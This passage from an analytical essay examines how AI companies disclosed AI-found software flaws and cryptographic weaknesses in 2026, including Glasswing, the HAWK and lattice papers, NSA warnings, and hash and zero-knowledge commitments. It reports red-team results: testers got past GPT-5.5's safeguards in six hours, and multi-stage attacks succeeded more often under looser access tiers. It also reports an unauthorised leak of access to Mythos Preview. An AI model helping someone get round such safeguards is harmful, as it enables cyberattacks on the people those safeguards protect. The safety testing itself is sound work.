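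The partners' own totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, in a survey of a limited number of partners, they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This count does not show how many flaws the partners repaired.

Critics doubted that the programme had achieved much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. By November, the security company VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of those flaws. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time.

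VulnCheck also cited a rise in findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while reports waited. But the rise doesn't measure rediscovery by outsiders, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. It shows that Anthropic had counted some flaws more than once.

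The objection about false alarms is stronger. Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure leaves out reports that nobody reviewed. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and concluded that 19 described no security flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Six more described real but minor flaws. Sending unchecked reports gives defenders earlier notice but leaves them to do the checking.

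To partly answer the complaint that outsiders must take its word, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it plans to report. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the finding's text. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the text has changed.

The developer in the waterworks example could publish a hash of its findings on the day its test ended, and later use it to prove what it had known by then. The hash would not show that the findings were correct or that anyone had told the manufacturer. It would prove the date only if outsiders saw it at the time, and some of the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records.

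### Who was left out

Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States complained that limiting the model to US organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute put them at a disadvantage, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In the United States, CISA, which helps companies defend themselves, reportedly had no access in April, although the NSA was reportedly using the model.

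In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI should be running such partnerships. She said AI companies could now set the terms and decide whom to invite. She also doubted that organisations with fewer resources would benefit much, since critical infrastructure is very hard to patch. A small waterworks, for example, might gain more from a week of a technician's time than from access to the model.

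The early partners could not always warn those without access, because confidentiality agreements restricted what they could share. The partners had asked for these agreements, which may have protected them from embarrassment. A bank that found a flaw in software used across the industry, for example, might not have been free to warn other banks. In May Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, wrote that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

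Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, compared the announcement to telling people a bomb was about to fall on them and offering to sell them a shelter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month, with filters to block dangerous requests and a separate programme for vetted security workers. The UK institute found the model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, and its testers found a way past the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. So Anthropic's partners had a head start of only a few weeks over anyone who could get past OpenAI's filters.

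### What a leaked login gives away

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April, within weeks of its announcement. Transformer took the leak as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why counting organisations rather than people understates the risk. If each of the 50 partners let 20 people use the model, 1,000 people would have access, not counting Anthropic's own staff and suppliers. At the leak rate assumed in the earlier model, the chance of a leak in the first month would be about 10%. With 200 partners, it would be about 33%.

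The damage also depends on what the stolen access allows. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multi-stage attacks five times each under different safeguards. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest level of special access, meant for defensive work, four attempts succeeded. With the next level, meant for teams that simulate attacks, 34 succeeded. A thief would therefore gain far more from an attack-simulation account than from a defender's.

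Anthropic can cancel a stolen login, which limits the harm to what the thief did before anyone noticed, but it cannot recall a leaked list of unpatched flaws.

### Five questions about early access

Aspen Digital published a proposal for fairer rules, which its authors call "Responsible Advanced Access". They want the rules for early access to be public, as the rules for disclosing flaws already are, while the sensitive details stay private. All four work for Comcast, a telecommunications company that might qualify for early access under such rules. They ask five questions, which Anthropic has answered only in part:

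- Who is eligible? The authors would favour organisations whose failure would endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and those best placed to find important flaws. Anthropic now says what kinds of applicant qualify for each level, whereas the first partners joined by invitation.
- What must participants do? They should protect the model, test in an organised way and share what they learn. Anthropic forbids attack simulations on systems that participants have no authority to test, and generally requires them to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse.
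- In what order do organisations get access? The authors want access to widen in phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200, and then opened applications.
- Who coordinates? They suggest existing bodies in which government and industry already work together. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest level with the US government.
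- Who sets the rules and enforces them? Anthropic still does most of this itself.

The US government's role could revive the complaint from abroad, because a European bank that wanted the highest level would need a review involving American officials. An industry body might be fairer, but its members could keep out competitors. The paper warns of this danger in the current system, where a company with early access may gain a commercial advantage over others in its sector.

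Agreeing on public criteria takes time, and Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year. It could still have published provisional criteria in April and revised them later.

### When immediate publication is safe: HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its Mythos models had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The other was on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere to protect data. Neither attack threatened a system in use, as the blog Cryptography Engineering explains.

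HAWK was partway through standardization, but nobody had deployed it. The attack roughly halved its security in bits, so a scheme meant to withstand 2^128 steps of computation could be broken in about 2^64. The designers could have compensated by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they withdrew it the next day.

AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Cryptographers routinely study versions with fewer rounds, and the new attack modestly improved on a 2013 attack against seven rounds. The attacker would first have to get the secret key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

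Publishing the HAWK attack at once made sense because HAWK had no users for attackers to harm, and its designers and the people choosing the next standard could act on the result immediately. A private report and a 90-day wait would have kept cryptographers working on a scheme with a serious weakness. Anyone could also check the attack by running its code, which broke a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, whereas the AES attack is too large to run, so experts have to check the reasoning.

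Publishing the attacks did reveal that a model could make such discoveries, which might encourage someone to try it on cryptography in use. But this was already well known by then. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test published alongside the attacks, in which five models, one of them open-weight, broke between 65% and 86% of a set of schemes with known practical weaknesses.

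The HAWK attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard, because Falcon relies on a different mathematical problem. Publishing the attack would have been riskier if it did. A developer should look for such connections before publishing, since an attack on an unused scheme may contain most of an attack on one in use. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the weaknesses they reported later in the year, which affected cryptography that people rely on.

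### When the owner hears too late

Coordinated disclosure cannot help if the finder first reports the problem too late. In 2026 an incident involving OpenAI affected an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June, OpenAI was aware of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. Unlike a test finding, this had already happened to the government's own system, so the government needed to investigate it.

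The government heard about the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI could not have reported it before learning of it in August, but it had known for 10 to 40 days when the government was told. Project Zero and Anthropic both set a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using. Those targets are for repair and publication, so the private report should come sooner.

Until 10 September, officials had no warning from OpenAI that they should check the portal's records, work out how it was accessed or find out whether anyone's information was at risk. A developer does not need to finish its own investigation before warning the owner. A short message with the date of the access and the accounts or pages involved would be enough for the owner to start checking.

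## Public warnings that withhold the finding

Someone warning the owner of a single website can tell them which pages to check. The cryptography that protects the internet has billions of users and no single owner, so a warning that reaches all of them also reaches attackers. In December 2026, the US government tried to tell people that AI companies had found weaknesses in this cryptography without revealing what the weaknesses were. The warning followed a week of rumours and came two days after Anthropic published unrelated research. Some news reports treated the rumours, the research and the warning as one story.

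Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a device check who signed a piece of software. Most systems use either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. The US standards agency NIST has therefore adopted post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

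### Rumours in late November

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately sent its new results on lattices to several cryptographers in November. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". The next day *Nature* published a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough.

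Aaronson wrote again on 27 November. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "specific information" that a major theoretical result was coming, one that would not put systems in use in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of more serious breaks but did not know whether they were real. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading Aaronson.

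That weekend the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) launched a website. Its 21 members, cryptographers from universities and industry, offered advice on how to disclose a break in cryptography and tell those affected. The site listed one statement, marked "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site at about 3:30 on Sunday morning, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then explained that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything. But people naturally thought there was a break, because a group that advised on disclosing them had a statement on the way. The group could have avoided this by launching the site and the statement together.

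The most frightening rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could expose traffic protected by RSA. On 28 November, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that no public information confirmed the rumour (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

### The lattice papers of 30 November

On Monday evening Anthropic published four papers on lattices, and CIRG published its assessment. The main result was a quantum-computer method for attacking some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

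A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 10,000 the new attack is much faster, taking about 2^2,346 steps against 2^3,000, but at n = 500 it is far slower, taking about 2^721 steps against 2^150. Reviewers told NPR that the real attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

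Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys small. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG advised people to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems.

NPR reported that the fears of the previous week had "proved unfounded". The lattice papers gave no reason to doubt that, but OpenAI and Anthropic had found other weaknesses, which they reported to the government but not to the public.

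### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it, according to the text published by the NSA.

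Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call to upgrade but did not say who had found what.

The *Financial Times* linked the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. It also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research or restrict it to small teams, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026). The request came before the rumours, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of German press coverage.

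On 5 December the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, according to the joint statement published by OpenAI. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected cryptography or say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

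| Date | Who had inside knowledge | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 November | OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials knew of the weaknesses; several cryptographers and US officials had the lattice drafts | Nothing about either |
| 25–29 November | The same people, plus a few who had heard about the lattice results | Experts expected an announcement |
| 30 November | OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials still kept the weaknesses secret | The lattice results and an independent assessment of them |
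| 2 December | Large technology companies had received a briefing | AI companies had found something that affected some cryptography in use |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received a briefing from the NSA | The press named the two companies; a British official said the discovery was real and separate from the lattice results |
| 5 December | No newly reported recipients | The companies confirmed the discoveries and said the post-quantum standards were unaffected |

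### Why waiting is costly

An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted conversation today can still record it, including the messages in which the two computers agreed on a key. If that key-agreement method fails in ten years, the eavesdropper can recover the key and read the conversation. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this strategy "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting data for it. Upgrading the encryption protects only conversations that take place after the upgrade.

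Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and attackers will be able to break its encryption in 10. If the hospital takes four years to upgrade, attackers will eventually read four more years of records that should still be secret, rather than one if it upgrades within a year. The hospital could learn from the warning that 10 years might be too optimistic, but not what number to use instead.

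Signatures work differently, because an attacker has to forge one while devices still accept it. An organisation that upgrades in time is safe, even if someone recorded all its old signatures. But some devices have the signature check fixed in their hardware. A waterworks may run a pump controller for twenty years, and anyone who learns to forge the manufacturer's signature in that time could install their own software on it. The NSA singled out this problem and advised buyers to demand quantum-resistant protection before they buy equipment.

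### What organisations could do without the details

Operators could follow the NSA's advice without knowing the weakness. The agency advised them to list where they use cryptography, require post-quantum methods in new purchases, plan to replace old hardware and make sure they can change algorithms quickly, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It also advised them to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix at once. New national security purchases had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January anyway, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes.

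This works because the post-quantum standards can replace both RSA and elliptic curves, so the remedy is the same whichever is weaker. Similarly, advising plants to disconnect a pump controller lowered the risk in the earlier calculation without giving more people the details.

But organisations could not tell which systems to upgrade first. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the joint statement gave banks no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography. A bank might use RSA in its payment network and elliptic curves in its phone app, and have enough engineers to upgrade only one this year. It can rank the two by how long their data must stay secret and how hard they are to replace, but without knowing which cryptography is affected, it may upgrade the less exposed system first.

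The bank would also struggle to judge a temporary fix. The NSA suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The time gained depends on how much harder the longer keys make an attack, and only someone who knows the weakness can judge that.

Officials and companies also gave attackers some clues. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, though it did not say that anyone had weakened them. The two AI companies said the weakness did not affect the post-quantum standards. Sources told the *Financial Times* that RSA with 2,048-bit keys was not at immediate risk. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, though they may have had other reasons for doing so. None of this identifies the weakness, but each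 reassurance about one system gives attackers more reason to examine the others.

### Confusion and what caused it

The NSA called the threat "significant" on the same day that it and two other agencies denied an "immediate and widespread" one. Both claims can be true, since a danger may be serious but several years away. But the denial would also be true if attackers could already break a few systems, or if they would be able to break most of them next year. The companies addressed part of this uncertainty on 5 December, when they said there was no immediate threat to the public. By then the government's warnings had caused confusion, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

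People guessed at what the warnings left out. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or that the NSA was worried about the lattice result. Elon Musk warned of danger early on 3 December but wrote a day later that there was "no immediate risk". On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, falsely claimed that there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

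The most harmful mistake was to connect the warning with the lattice papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited Anthropic's lattice research as one of the AI advances behind the NSA's advice. Those papers raised long-term doubts about the mathematics of the standards the NSA wanted people to adopt, so a reader who thought they had prompted the warning might have delayed upgrading. The agencies could have said on 2 December that the discoveries were separate. That would have given attackers a little information, but the companies disclosed it three days later.

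Some of what happened in those two weeks came before the warning, so it could not have been a reaction to the NSA. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency network, doubled its protocol security team on 24 November, eight days before the warning and a day before Aaronson's first post. It was responding to AI's general progress and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing. On 26 November, after the rumours had started, developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash called for an older part of their system to be retired sooner.

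Sabah reported on 4 December that cybersecurity shares had risen and cryptocurrency prices had swung sharply. Traders could have been responding to any of the rumours, the lattice papers, the official warning or the *Financial Times* report, which had all appeared within ten days.

Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that he believed the rumour about RSA had prompted the NSA's warning. But if the NSA had already asked the companies to restrict their research, officials were worried before the rumours began, though the rumours may have affected when they issued the warning.

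The warning also left organisations unequally informed. According to Sabah, the government had briefed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle, and they wanted more detail. Briefing such companies early makes sense because one change to a browser or a phone system can protect millions of people. Banks, hospitals and waterworks had to work from the public statements, though the agencies promised to engage with them more closely. Mozilla was not on the reported list but announced its move away from P-256 on the same day as Google. Either Mozilla acted on the public warning alone, or the list was incomplete.

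### The case for withholding and the case for openness

OpenAI and Anthropic argued that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research and may make the same discoveries, so defenders need time to prepare. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help a rival estimate how difficult the work is, but without them outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they told the government "promptly".

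The companies did not accept that keeping the findings secret required them to stop their research. Their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running tests (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

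Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, had argued for openness in an article on 20 November. He wanted AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing power to test them properly, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes him as saying that uncertainty about what the models can do "does real damage", because it confuses decisions about which systems to trust. He feared that people would needlessly abandon sound ones. The speculation over the following fortnight supports his claim about confusion.

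Cryptographers trust a system more when many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so failed attacks are useful evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the effort behind the attacks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If a thorough search would find such a flaw 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If a hasty search would find it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. CIRG therefore asked companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

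A list of systems that resisted attack also draws attention to the ones it omits, so a company that published everything except its successful attacks would reveal roughly which systems it had broken. It could avoid this by reporting only on the systems it wants people to adopt. Anthropic partly did so in November, when it said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured lattice systems.

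Giving academics access to the models carries a similar risk, since any of them might find the same weakness and leak it. A company could reduce this risk by having them work on its computers under its security rules. The joint statement does not address Peikert's proposals, but it includes his view that people come to trust cryptography because it survives repeated attempts to break it.

Critics had a stronger case against secrecy over the lattice papers. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it "shameful" to have kept them quiet for weeks, which he thought had caused unnecessary panic. thezvi replied that people would always complain about warnings until something went badly wrong. The attack was harmless in practice, so Anthropic had little security reason to wait, just as it had little with the HAWK attack in July. But experts needed time to check the work. Claude spent about a week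 on its AES attack, also published in July, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic could have announced in mid-November that outsiders were reviewing a theoretical result with no practical consequences. That might have prevented some of the panic without rushing the review.

### Review by trusted outsiders

People who cannot see a finding may still believe someone who has seen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed the NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said publicly that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. His statement was better evidence than the companies' word because he had no AI model to promote.

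A reviewer who endorses a claim is willing to stake their reputation on it, but the claim may still be wrong, and the reviewer may not have seen everything. The NCSC had heard about the discovery from the NSA, so the two agencies' statements are not fully independent. Both governments also employ codebreakers, and a sceptic may wonder whether they would be candid about a weakness they could use.

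CIRG could be a more independent reviewer. It assessed the lattice papers publicly, and readers could compare its conclusions with the papers. Its members serve in a personal capacity, though some have commercial ties. Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain company, and Justin Thaler is a research partner at the investment firm a16z. When the group launched, its website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention whether the group reviewed the weaknesses that the companies withheld.

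The companies' own behaviour is also evidence. They said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. A presidential order in June gave federal agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Moving early costs money, so a company is less likely to do it just to back up a claim. But AI companies are unusually attractive targets, so a small firm may not need to move as fast.

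### Publishing a hash now and the finding later

A discoverer can also publish a hash of the finding, a short string of characters that records it without revealing it. Anthropic already does this for software flaws it has not disclosed. Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. In the 1670s, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase and explained it two years later, which let him claim priority without telling his rivals what he knew.

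The discoverer should add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before calculating the hash, and later publish both the text and the salt. Without a salt, anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted an unsalted hash of its title. By 7:10 the next morning someone had worked out the title. An ordinary computer could have checked a million plausible titles in seconds. With a random 256-bit salt, even someone who guessed the right title would have had no practical way to confirm it.

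A published hash can prove what its author had written by a certain date, but not that it is true. A discoverer can publish hashes of a hundred different claims and later reveal only the claim that turned out to be right. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had published a hash of their report on the day they sent it to the government, it would not have proved that they reported the weaknesses promptly, since they might have known about them for months before writing the report.

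A hash also gives defenders no reason to act until the discoverer reveals the text behind it, because they can't tell from the hash whether that text describes a real attack.

### Proving a result without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can immediately convince people that someone has a solution with certain properties, while revealing nothing else about it. Google used one in spring 2026 to support a new estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. The estimate depended on an efficient quantum circuit (a list of operations for the computer), which Google kept secret. Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way.

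Readers commenting on Aaronson's post explained how the proof works. Google wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit as its input. The program generates test problems from a hash of the circuit, so Google could not pick problems that a faulty circuit happened to solve. It then simulates the circuit on 9,024 tests, counts the resources the circuit uses, and accepts the circuit only if it passes and stays within set limits. Google published a mathematical proof that the program had run on some circuit and accepted it. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuit.

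One circuit needed at most 1,175 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive type of operation). The other needed up to 1,425 logical qubits but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

One reader, Danylo Yakymenko, objected that Google had published only a hash, which might not come from the circuit Google described. Craig Gidney and Alex Meiburg replied that the proof tied the hash to a circuit that had passed the tests and met the limits. Yakymenko then agreed that the scheme looked plausible.

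Passing the tests is strong evidence that the circuit works, but it does not guarantee a correct answer to every problem. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of problems would have almost no chance of passing 9,024 random tests. One that was wrong on 1 in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time (0.9999^9,024), although such rare errors might not prevent the attack from working. Everyone also has to trust the public program and the proof software, since a serious bug in either could let a false claim through.

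The proof also didn't show how soon anyone could build the computer. Each logical qubit needs many physical ones. Another commenter complained that neither Google's paper nor a related one from Caltech demonstrated any new experimental capability. Some readers suspected that Google's motive was marketing or protecting its intellectual property. In the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), Marcel Tiepelt called the numbers unsurprising, because other researchers had published a similar estimate for RSA the year before, with the details.

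Hiding the circuit may not have kept it secret for long, either. Aaronson thought other groups might soon find a circuit of that size once they knew it existed. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 the discoverers of an attack announced it without the details, and someone else worked it out within a week. Aaronson had compared Google's caution with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publication. They said that if publication frightened people into upgrading, that might be what was needed.

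Another problem with using a zero-knowledge proof for the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic reported is that it would reveal what the method achieves, even though it would hide the method itself. Google could say openly that its circuit attacked elliptic curves because it was already well known that a quantum computer could break them. To prove something equally specific, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to name the cryptography they had weakened and say by how much. That would help a bank decide which systems to upgrade first, but it would also show attackers where to look. The companies could instead give the proof privately to the technology firms that had received briefings, but those firms would then hold the same sensitive information.
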